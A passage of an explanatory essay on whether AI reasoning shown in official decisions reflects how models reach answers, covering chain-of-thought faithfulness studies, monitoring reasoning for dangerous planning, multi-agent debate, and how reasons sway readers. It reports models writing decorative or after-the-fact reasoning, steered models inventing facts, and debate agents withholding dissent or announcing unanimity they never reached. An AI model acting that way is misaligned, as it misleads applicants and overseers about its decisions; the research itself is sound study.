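The five models were two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. All were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, but none was a reasoning model. One set of questions was about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. The others were about whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

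The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five models. The last two columns show how often a correct answer changed when the researchers removed the reasoning or replaced it with reasoning for the opposite answer.

| Questions | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Changed by removal | Changed by contrary reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10.4 to 11.8 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
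| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1.4 to 2.6 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | 7.4 to 11.2 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | −0.2 to 24.2 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

The evidence that models settle on an answer before reasoning is strongest for questions about social acceptability. The probes could predict nearly every answer, reasoning barely affected accuracy, and removing it changed at most one answer in 50. On logical deduction, the probes were much less accurate, and reasoning raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 percent. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers while they write.

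The measures don't always agree. On logical deduction, two of the Qwen models kept all 50 of their answers when the reasoning was removed, although the probes could not predict those answers well. The simple probe may have missed an answer that was already there. On sport, the probe predicted the larger Gemma model's answers with an AUC of 0.96, yet removing the reasoning changed 52 percent of them. That model got 77.8 percent of the sport questions right when asked for only an answer, so the ellipsis that replaced its reasoning may have disrupted its answers.

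On the anachronism questions, removing a model's reasoning and substituting altered reasoning lead to different conclusions about whether the reasoning affects the answer. Cox and colleagues take this to mean that a model can form an answer early and still change it when the reasoning it is given supports a different one. Another model, GPT-5, produced that contrary reasoning by editing the original. Without these edits, the models almost always gave the answer that the probe had predicted. Their own reasoning therefore probably did not really affect their answers, because it hardly ever led to a different one.

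### Steering and the Messi example

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's activations at every word the model wrote, a technique called steering. In the two-number example, adding (2, −1) to the average "no", (1, 2), gives the average "yes", (3, 1). They also tried random directions of the same size, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's answer. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering along the random directions, especially in the larger models.

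In one example, a model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible. When the researchers steered it towards answering "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and concluded that the sentence was plausible. The conclusion follows from the invented fact, so a reader who had never heard of Messi would have no reason to doubt it.

The invented fact may have led the model to answer "yes", in which case the reasoning did affect the answer. Other examples are harder to explain this way. One model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall. Its reasoning correctly repeated this and still supported its original answer, but the model changed its answer and rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

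Most steered reasoning was less tidy than either example. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the traces, and in a random sample of 200, it labelled 108 as containing both a false statement and a conclusion that did not follow. The steering was also strong; in the Messi example, the researchers added eight times the average difference between "yes" and "no". They kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed it directly towards "yes" without changing any earlier belief.

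The results were also much weaker for the one reasoning model they tried, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe worked well only on anachronisms, and steering changed only slightly more answers than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models do more of their reasoning in the trace itself, because their training rewards traces that lead to correct answers.

### Easy recall and hard science

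Boppana and colleagues studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains 198 graduate-level science questions. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations from the trace so far.
- The researchers cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately.
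- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and could reply that it did not yet indicate an answer.

On the recall questions, the first two methods could often identify the answer from the beginning, long before Gemini could. The researchers call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were still undecided. They measured this by comparing how quickly the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose during the trace. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model arrived at it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat even on the hard science questions.

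When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90 percent from the start and did not change. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, the model noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

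Boppana and colleagues found some evidence that a model's written changes of mind reflect real deliberation. On recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realizations made up 2 percent of the steps in those responses and 4.5 percent in the rest, so they were more common when the model was unsure. However, they did not reliably occur when its belief shifted. Reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in DeepSeek-R1's belief on recall questions but not on science questions, and in GPT-OSS they tended to come before the shifts. The answer may therefore have changed before or after the sentence beginning "Wait".

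Difficulty also depends on the model. Among versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe could generally identify the answer earlier in the reasoning of larger models than in that of smaller ones. A question that one model has to work through may therefore be recall for its successor, and an office that upgrades its software could get better answers that depend less on the displayed reasoning.

### Which steps affect the answer

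A model may also reach its answer partway through the trace. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for that point in three reasoning models by cutting off each trace after every sentence and asking for an answer. They used only traces in which the reasoning had clearly made a difference. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, on average nearer the middle of the trace than the end. Gemma 4 26B typically reached that point after 13 to 23 percent of the trace, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68 percent. The timing depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the questions.

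The text before the jump affected the answer much more than the text after it. Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs when the altered numbers came before the jump, and in 95 percent when they came after it. The later text often contained hedging and rechecking, so the passages that looked most careful could have the least effect.

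In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave each reasoning step a "true-thinking score". They slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer at that point, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step was needed, and once with the earlier steps also altered, to test whether the step could lead to the answer on its own. The score is the average size of the two changes, whether confidence rose or fell.

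Suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 95 to 93 percent when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40 to 10 percent when they are not. The changes are 0.02 and 0.30, so the step scores their average, 0.16. The model barely needed the step because the earlier ones already pointed to the answer, but without them, much of its confidence would have depended on it.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, about 35 percent of the steps in Kimi-K2.6's traces were decorative, as were nearly 60 percent in Qwen3.6-35B's and nearly 30 percent in Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Some of the decorative steps were checks of earlier work. In one case, the researchers corrupted the steps before a check and left the check correct, but the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most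 of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps.

Decorative and useful steps were mixed together, so a reader can't skip to the useful ones. But the score applies mainly to mathematics, where a wrong number should change the result. In the café owner's letter, changing "complained twice" to "complained three times" might not change the model's answer, even if the complaints were decisive.

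### When the model needs its reasoning

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues that written reasoning can be very informative when a model needs it to do the task. METR compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad, which a model has little need to use for information it can process at once. The hints in many earlier experiments, such as a professor's opinion, were this simple.

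METR gave three models mathematics problems that they could not solve, together with clues to the answers. Some clues took work to decipher. In one, an exchange of emails gave the answer as 4 more than the original length in inches of a piece of pasta. A donkey had eaten 3 inches of the pasta and left 8, so the model had to work out that the original length was 11 and then add 4 to get 15. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model had plausibly neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue.

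METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the model had used one. o3 recognized 99.3 percent of the runs in which the model used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the runs in which it did not. Even when the clue was simple enough to use without reasoning, o3 detected its use in about 99 percent of cases. A careful reader can evidently still detect something that the reasoning leaves out.

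This is strong evidence that the reasoning is useful for METR's main purpose, detecting dangerous behaviour that requires planning, but weaker support for publishing it as an explanation. METR counted a trace as faithful if it showed every major step, even if the model claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. Such a trace would still alert someone monitoring the model, but a licence applicant needs to know where the numbers came from. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they otherwise often ignored.

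An influence can also act through reasoning that never mentions it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that didn't mention the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, along with the opening sentences of that reasoning. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. In these cases, the hint affected the answer through a series of small shifts in the reasoning.

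### Eligibility and tone

Public bodies could use language models to decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or whether a complaint is abusive. Some of these judgments may resemble the easy tasks. Deciding whether a complaint is abusive, for example, is similar to deciding whether an action is socially acceptable, a task on which Cox and colleagues found that small models had nearly always settled on an answer before reasoning. Fox also requested a quick classification by asking whether a grant related "at all" to DEI.

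Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, provide some evidence from a wider range of questions, including common sense and law school admission tests. Reasoning changed the initial answer in about a quarter of cases, both for instruction-tuned models and for models trained directly to reason. For models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, the figure was 65 percent. Pre-commitment on such questions therefore depends heavily on the model's training. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect, since the model may have considered an alternative and rejected it.

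Eligibility is often harder to judge than tone. A rule with one income limit may need little reasoning, but applying a rule whose exceptions have their own exceptions is closer to logical deduction. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared eight language models with a formal rule engine and found that the models went wrong on long chains of exceptions. The models had to return the "eligible" field before the "reasoning" field, the same order as in Fox's prompt to ChatGPT. An office that used this order could accidentally make its displayed reasons irrelevant to the decision.

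A model may also treat a question as easy when it isn't. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and letting it reason at length made little difference. Its activations, measured in 22 runs, suggest that it leaned towards walking before it made a recommendation, even in most of the runs where it recommended driving. The sample is small. An eligibility file can contain a similar trap, such as one unusual fact that reverses the normal result.

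No study discussed here has tested whether a model settles a real public eligibility or tone decision before it writes its reasons, and nobody appears to have published such a test. Several recent papers on similar decisions examine something else:

- Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, checked whether models stated all the grounds for decisions under written rules, and found them incomplete in an average of 40.2 percent of correct answers.
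- Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of refusals that a separate rule system had already made, and asked whether acting on them would help the applicant.
- *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) audited AI hiring systems by comparing their explanations with the résumés, which does not establish what the model computed.

The closest causal test is another experiment by Macar and colleagues, in which Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate for an IT job. The researchers let the model continue many times from different points in its reasoning. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified made an interview much less likely, so the reasoning did affect a decision about a person. But the researchers had to choose eight prompts on which the model's answer varied from run to run. The model was least likely to have settled on an answer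 in advance for those prompts, so the result doesn't show how often it did so for others.

Some evidence suggests reasoning can matter for value judgments too. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), asking two models to consider what was at stake before acting brought their choices closer to their own moral judgments, more than an unrelated writing task of the same length did. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had models allocate tasks in a simulation, and limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered its fairness score from 0.59 to 0.45. Neither experiment involved a public body, but both are reasons not to assume that every judgment about people is settled before the reasoning is written.

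For now, an office can only estimate the risk from the kind of question it asks. If a letter tells someone their complaint was abusive, the model could probably have decided this as soon as it read the complaint, and may have written its reasons afterwards. If the café owner's letter includes a calculation of how many people can leave through the exit, followed by an analysis of two exemptions, the model is more likely to have needed those steps to reach its answer.

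## Whether discussion among AI agents changes the verdict

An office could have several models discuss the file instead of relying on one that may settle its answer early. Its letter to the café owner would then include a transcript of AI agents disagreeing and reaching a verdict. Such a panel combines voting with discussion, and one can affect the verdict much more than the other. If most of the agents answered "refuse" before the discussion and most still did afterwards, counting their first answers would have given the same verdict.

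### How a panel reaches a verdict

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the usual procedure for multi-agent debate. Each agent first answers the question alone. In every later round, it receives the question again with its own latest response and those of the other agents, and is told to use them "carefully as additional advice" when revising its answer. After the last round, a program picks the most common final answer. The agents are often copies of one model, whose first answers differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random.

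Majority voting is the most common way to end a debate. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) found it in 46.4 percent of the 97 systems that had a defined method for reaching a final answer. Researchers can therefore apply the removal test to a panel by counting the votes before the agents read each other's answers.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's panel of AI models, which looks for mistakes in another model's reasoning. Each juror first reads the reasoning alone and lists the faulty steps. A moderator model, which cannot see the reasoning, then decides which juror speaks next and when to stop. The output gives the mistakes the jurors agreed on, a confidence score, any dissenting views and the reason the discussion ended. Amazon built the panel for developers, but an agency that published panel verdicts could use a similar format.

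### The vote before anyone speaks

Suppose that five agents must each answer "grant" or "refuse", and that each is right 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one agent's mistake about a file does not make the others more likely to be wrong about it. The majority is right when three, four or five agents are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

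The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three agents are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. The panel is right about 84 percent of the time, 14 percentage points more than a single agent, before the agents read one another's arguments.

Shared errors reduce this advantage. Suppose one file in five contains an outdated floor plan that misleads all five agents, and on the other files each agent is independently right 87.5 percent of the time. Each agent is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 79 percent of the time. Adding agents cannot raise that figure above 80 percent, because the whole panel fails on the misleading files. If the agents always made the same mistakes, the panel would be no better than one agent. Copies of one model reading the same file probably share many of their errors.

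### Why discussion can leave average accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also analysed debate mathematically. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it has seen, including its own.

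This works much like a Pólya urn, a standard example in probability theory. Imagine an urn with seven white balls for the right answer and three black balls for the wrong one. Five agents each draw a ball, announce its colour and put it back. They then add five new balls in the colours they announced. On average 3.5 of the new balls are white, so the expected share of white balls is the same as before:

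(7 + 5 × 0.7) / (10 + 5) = 10.5 / 15 = 0.7

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. The share of white balls can still change in any one debate, rising to 80 percent if all five agents draw white and falling to 60 percent if only two do. Across many debates, the rises and falls cancel out.

The result depends on a symmetry condition. Each agent's belief in the right answer must equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees, including itself. The condition holds when the agents start identical and all see each other's answers, as with the shared urn. It can fail when three agents are in a line and only the middle one sees both of the others' answers.

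The model also assumes that agents only count answers, so a good argument has no more influence than a bad one. It therefore shows only that discussion brings no average improvement if agents ignore the quality of arguments, not that good arguments are useless.

The martingale describes the average agent, and the majority can do slightly worse. In the urn example, most of the first five draws are white about 83.7 percent of the time. After the agents add the new balls, this falls to about 82.6 percent for the next five draws. The first draws now affect all the agents, so their errors are no longer independent.

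Discussion can also change many verdicts without changing average accuracy. If a panel discusses 100 licence applications, corrects ten wrong verdicts and reverses ten right ones, its accuracy stays the same, but 20 applicants get a different answer because of the discussion.

### How votes and debates compare in practice

Choi and colleagues tested panels of five agents on seven sets of questions, with debates of two, three and five rounds. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a vote without discussion was right 76.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 73.8 percent for the best debate format. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4 and 69.9 percent. A single agent averaged 72.1 percent with Qwen and 62.0 percent with Llama, so using a panel helped, but voting alone helped more than debate.

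With Qwen, the vote's whole lead over the debate came from arithmetic, where the vote got 99 percent of the problems right and the debate got 76 percent. On the other six sets, they were almost equal, at 73.2 percent for the vote and 73.4 percent for the debate. With Llama, the vote was still ahead when arithmetic was left out.

The average accuracy of the individual agents changed little from round to round on most sets, as the martingale predicts. On formal logic, however, discussion lowered the Qwen agents' average accuracy from 49.4 percent in the first round to 40.5 percent in the fifth.

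Some earlier reports that debate beat voting may partly reflect how software extracted the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues used an earlier study's method on school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3 percent and voting 67.0. When they made the agents state their answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 percent and voting 94.0.

An agent may also change its answer during a debate without being influenced by the others, because models sometimes change their answers when asked again. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared debate with a control in which three agents reconsidered the question equally often without seeing each other's responses. The table shows the results for three small models, with differences in percentage points. The last two columns show how often agents that changed their answer had settled on the new one before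 writing any reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, debate minus first vote | Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus control | Settled early, debate | Settled early, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 | +3.1 | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +7.4 | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 | +3.6 | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Accuracy rose only slightly, but the verdicts changed more. When a panel began with a 2–1 split and ended in unanimity, its final answer differed from the initial majority's in 17 to 27 percent of cases.

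To measure how early agents settled on an answer, Batra and colleagues made each agent answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before it wrote an explanation. In about half to two-thirds of the cases where an agent later changed its answer, it already gave the new answer at this point. The explanation it then wrote therefore often came too late to have caused the change.

The messages the agents read did influence them. In Qwen, a message's reasoning had more than twice the effect of its stated answer when the researchers tested the two separately. They removed only the line containing the final answer, so the reasoning may still have made the answer obvious. Even so, an agent's reasoning can apparently influence other agents' answers without having affected that agent's own answer.

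Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent voters a panel of three was worth:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. The panel counts as three voters if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. After twelve rounds of debate on questions they had initially disagreed about, three agents counted as between 1.02 and 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control. Their unanimous answer was therefore hardly better evidence than a single agent's answer.

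### A jury that could not agree

Discussion can also leave nearly every agent's verdict unchanged. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, gave twelve agents the roles of the jurors in the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*. In the film, eleven jurors begin by voting to convict a young man of murdering his father, and the dissenter gradually persuades them to acquit. The agents all had the same case file, with eight pieces of evidence, and voted every twelve turns. A run ended when they reached a unanimous verdict or when the votes stayed the same for three consecutive rounds.

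Ersoz ran the simulation 18 times, nine with OpenAI's GPT-4o and nine with Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and 17 of the runs ended in a hung jury. Agents in the GPT-4o juries changed their votes about once per run on average under every set of instructions. Those in the Llama juries changed their votes an average of twice per run with the standard instructions and six times when the prompt told them not to cling to their first instinct. The only verdict was an acquittal by a Llama jury whose agents had chosen their own starting votes.

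In every run, the agents cited at least six of the eight pieces of evidence, but the number of citations did not predict vote changes. The agents discussed the knife and the eyewitnesses much as the film's jurors do, with almost no effect on the result. Some agents, mostly in the Llama runs, announced a unanimous verdict that the jury had not reached.

The simulation covers one fictional case and two older models, with only three runs for each combination of model and instructions. The roles also made persuasion harder. In two of the three conditions, eleven jurors had instructions to start by voting guilty, and some jurors had roles that made them bigoted or uninterested in the case. Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback, but the two models differ in other ways, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of that training.

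The agents in Batra and colleagues' experiment had no such roles and were instructed to treat each other's opinions as advice. By the twelfth round, between 94 and 99 percent of the panels that had initially disagreed were unanimous. Whether a panel agrees or deadlocks may therefore depend more on its instructions than on the strength of the arguments.

### When discussion helps

Discussion can improve accuracy if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) explains how this fits with the martingale result, citing a 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues. In that analysis, a single clearly correct first answer makes the other agents more likely to be right in the next round. Under the analysis's assumptions, debate can beat the initial vote because the agents do more than count answers.

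The right answer then has to come up, and the panel has to recognize it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the effect of discussion into three parts:

gain = minority answers recovered + new right answers found − right verdicts spoiled

Suppose the first vote is right on 700 of 1,000 files, and a minority of agents has the right answer on another 150. If discussion corrects the verdict on 60 of those 150 and on 10 files that every agent had got wrong, but makes 35 of the 700 right verdicts wrong, the panel ends up with 735 right verdicts. Its accuracy rises by only 3.5 percentage points, although at least 105 verdicts have changed.

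In experiments with panels of four agents, the first vote was right 76.1 percent of the time. Having a model choose between the agents' first answers raised this to only about 76.5 percent, but three rounds of discussion followed by the same step raised it to 78.5 percent. On one set of mathematics problems, however, all four panels built from the model OLMo 3 did worse after discussion, even though a minority of agents had the right answer to some questions the panel got wrong.

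In another of their experiments, agents received either correct or incorrect reasoning of the same length, with all mention of the answer removed. The correct reasoning made the agents favour the right answer more than the incorrect reasoning did, for both models and both question sets tested. The agents therefore responded to the content of an argument, which the urn model leaves out.

A panel of agents is more likely to contain a right answer if its members start with different answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, generated ten first answers and selected five as varied as possible. With this selection, at least one agent started with the right answer in 91 percent of Qwen debates, up from 79 percent.

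They also trained the agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take the others' ratings into account. In the urn example, this is like adding two balls for a confident answer and one for an unsure one. If the right answers are the confident ones, the expected share of white balls rises from 70 to about 75 percent after one round. With varied first answers and trained confidence, the Qwen panel scored 61.9 percent on formal logic, compared with 54.8 percent for an ordinary vote. On school mathematics, it scored 93.2 percent, compared with 90.8 percent for the vote. The benefit depends on the training, because models are often confident when they are wrong.

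Other reported gains are small. *HCP-MAD* (2026), which uses debate among different kinds of agents, reports a score of 54.04 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 52.53 percent for a simple vote. These percentages are consistent with a test of 198 questions, in which case the difference would be three questions.

Most of the benefit of Amazon's panel seems to come from collecting independent opinions. Wang and colleagues scored panels from 0 to 100 on how well they caught faulty steps without flagging sound ones. Three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 after discussion, 13 points more than the best of them alone. When one model combined their separate findings without discussion, the score was 80.3. A strict majority vote did much worse than discussion because panel members often flagged different steps. For a task like this, comparing discussion only with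 a simple vote would overstate how much discussion adds.

### When dissent stays hidden

Discussion cannot correct a wrong majority if the agents who disagree with it keep quiet. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, looked for this by comparing the answer each agent gave publicly with the one it gave when told that nobody would see it. They derived a threshold for how much dissent the agents can withhold before a correct minority can no longer win over the panel:

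c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here γ is how much more often agents that encounter dissent switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and a is how often an agent that publicly goes along with the majority also privately adopts the majority's answer. If γ is 0.3 and a is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6, so a correct minority can still grow even if dissenting agents state the majority's answer half the time. If a is 0.6 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.33 and the same panel stays wrong.

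The researchers tested nine models on problems that agents could solve only by combining clues each of them held. Discussion helped less the further a panel was above its threshold, and instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding. When the researchers forced agents to state the majority's answer every time, the benefit almost disappeared. The same pattern appeared on two of three outside sets of questions and was unclear on the third.

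The private answers may not be what a model believes, and the measure counts an agent as withholding even if the majority has persuaded it. But a public transcript alone would not show whether any agent answered differently in private.

### What a published panel transcript should disclose

An office that publishes a panel's discussion should include the vote each agent cast before reading the others' responses. Ersoz also recommends comparing final votes with first votes. If the café owner's letter showed only that five agents agreed on "refuse", she might take that as five separate judgments against her. If it also showed a first vote of three to two for refusal, she would know that two agents changed their answers after seeing the others' responses, and that the unanimous result is weaker evidence than it looks.

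The office should also collect and publish private votes before and after the discussion, as the experiments by Mansuri and colleagues suggest. A private "grant" from an agent that publicly answered "refuse" would matter in an appeal. The office should count the final votes itself, since an agent may announce an agreement that the agents have not reached.

Readers also need to know how the office set up the panel:

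- which models it used, and whether the agents were copies of one model
- what roles, starting positions and instructions it gave them
- what information each agent could see
- who moderated the discussion, what ended it and how the panel reached its final verdict

How a message's source is described can affect the outcome. Batra and colleagues found that an agent gave more weight to a message when told that its source had a good track record. Another agent's message also had more influence when the same text was labelled as the reading agent's own earlier response.

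A complete record of the votes in one case cannot show that the discussion caused a change, because the agents might have changed their answers on a second attempt anyway. The office should therefore run the same panel on a sample of closed files with and without discussion, giving the agents the same number of chances to reconsider in both versions. It could then publish how often the majority changed in each version and, where the right result is known, how many verdicts the discussion corrected and how many it made wrong. If the verdicts were nearly always the same without discussion, the office should present the result as a vote and not cite the discussion as its basis.

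## What visible reasoning does to the people who read it

An office may publish a panel's discussion in the hope that the transcript will make the verdict easier to accept, even though a simple vote would have given the same verdict. The third condition for legitimation theater is that the transcript has this effect, which depends on the readers. The café owner and her neighbours can accept the refusal or contest it. An officer who reads the machine's paragraphs before signing can also act on them. Experiments on people who receive decisions therefore test the third condition, and experiments on people who make them test the second link.

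### Why losing parties accept fair procedures

The expectation that giving reasons makes people more likely to accept a decision comes largely from research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority reaches a decision. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, drew on interviews with 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. How fair they thought the procedure was strongly influenced their satisfaction with the outcome and their opinion of the authorities. Tyler and Meares (2014), in *The Jurisprudence of Procedural Justice*, wrote that fair procedure matters more to the public than agreement with the decision.

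There is also some evidence about behaviour, beyond the opinions people give in interviews. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes a study of litigants in US federal courts in nine states who had to go through arbitration but could reject the award and ask for a trial. Their perception of the hearing's fairness predicted acceptance more strongly than the size of the award did, with standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20 (0 would mean no association). These figures don't prove that perceived fairness caused acceptance, because litigants already inclined to accept may have judged the hearing more kindly.

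Most of this research is about letting people tell their side of the story and treating them with respect, and a printed rationale does neither. But Bies reports in *Beyond 'Voice'* that a decision-maker who justifies a decision also seems fairer, whether or not people had a say beforehand.

Tyler and his colleague Allan Lind argued that people value a hearing partly because it shows respect, not only because it might change the result. MacCoun found this encouraging but also troubling, because it leaves people "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". An authority could hear people respectfully without letting anything they say affect its decision.

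The outcome of a decision can matter more to people than the procedure behind it. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer found that the strongest single predictor of whether people accepted an AI system's allocation of resources was whether it favoured them.

### Reasons with no content

In 1978 the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment on whether a reason needs any content to be effective. A researcher approached people at a university photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others also heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The table shows how many let the researcher go first.

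| Reason given | To copy 5 pages | To copy 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the request was for five pages, but no better than giving no reason when it was for twenty. The researchers concluded that people respond to the form of an explanation when little is at stake, and pay attention to its content when agreeing would inconvenience them. The groups had only 15 to 25 people each, so the percentages are uncertain.

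On this account, the café owner is likely to read the four paragraphs critically, because she could lose her late trade. Someone who glances at them on the office's website may accept them simply because they look like reasons.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate the fairness of three imaginary decisions in official letters, about moving an asylum seeker, a daycare place and a university application. Some participants read only the decision. Others also read an empty reason, that the decision followed "the applicable regulations", which is true of any lawful decision. A third group read the general rule instead. Two more groups read the rule and either why it led to this result or what would have had to be different for another result. Half the letters had an official's signature, and the other half described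 the decision as fully automated.

The table shows how much each addition raised the fairness rating on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| Addition to the letter | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What would have had to be different | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Why the rule led to this result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

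The empty reason helped, but for automated decisions it had only a quarter of the effect of a specific one. People rated an official's decision more than half a point fairer than a machine's when neither came with reasons, but specific reasons for both cut that gap to about 0.2 points.

These effects are modest. The reasons, the type of decision-maker and the participants' own backgrounds together explained only 7 to 12 percent of the variation in ratings, depending on the scenario.

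Henning and Langenbach invented the decisions, so nobody had weighed the reasons in the letters. One letter told a mother that the daycare centres she had chosen had no free places. Participants could not check this, so a false statement would have raised their ratings just as much. An office that wants people to accept its decisions therefore gains more from a detailed account of the case than from a stock phrase, and a language model can write such an account for every file at very little cost.

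### Explanations and the intention to appeal

A study by researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked about something closer to acceptance than to fairness. It had 859 UK adults imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and a third received no explanation.

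Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 on a seven-point scale among people given no explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Explanations also raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to a feeling that the court had shown respect.

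A fall of 0.8 or 0.9 points is substantial for a few sentences of text. But participants who read an explanation still leaned slightly toward appealing, with an average just above the scale's midpoint of 4. The comparison group was also told unusually little, since the court used AI to rule against them and explained nothing about it. So an office that replaces an officer's written reasons with a machine's might not see any gain.

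The general description of the AI lowered people's intention to appeal almost as much as the explanation of the recommendation did. People deciding whether to appeal need to know what might be wrong with their ruling, but a description of how the software works would be the same for every litigant. This fits the researchers' view that people were responding more to respect than to information about their case.

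No participant in this experiment lost a real case, and people who intend to appeal may not do so. The Nuffield Foundation's evidence review *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted procedures affect the people whose cases go through them in the UK justice system. The arbitration study MacCoun describes is the closest evidence on actual behaviour, but it did not involve AI.

Displayed reasoning therefore probably makes people more willing to accept a decision, at least compared with no explanation. The experiments suggest an effect of roughly one point in seven, which satisfies the third condition but leaves many people unpersuaded.

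### Officials who know something the machine does not

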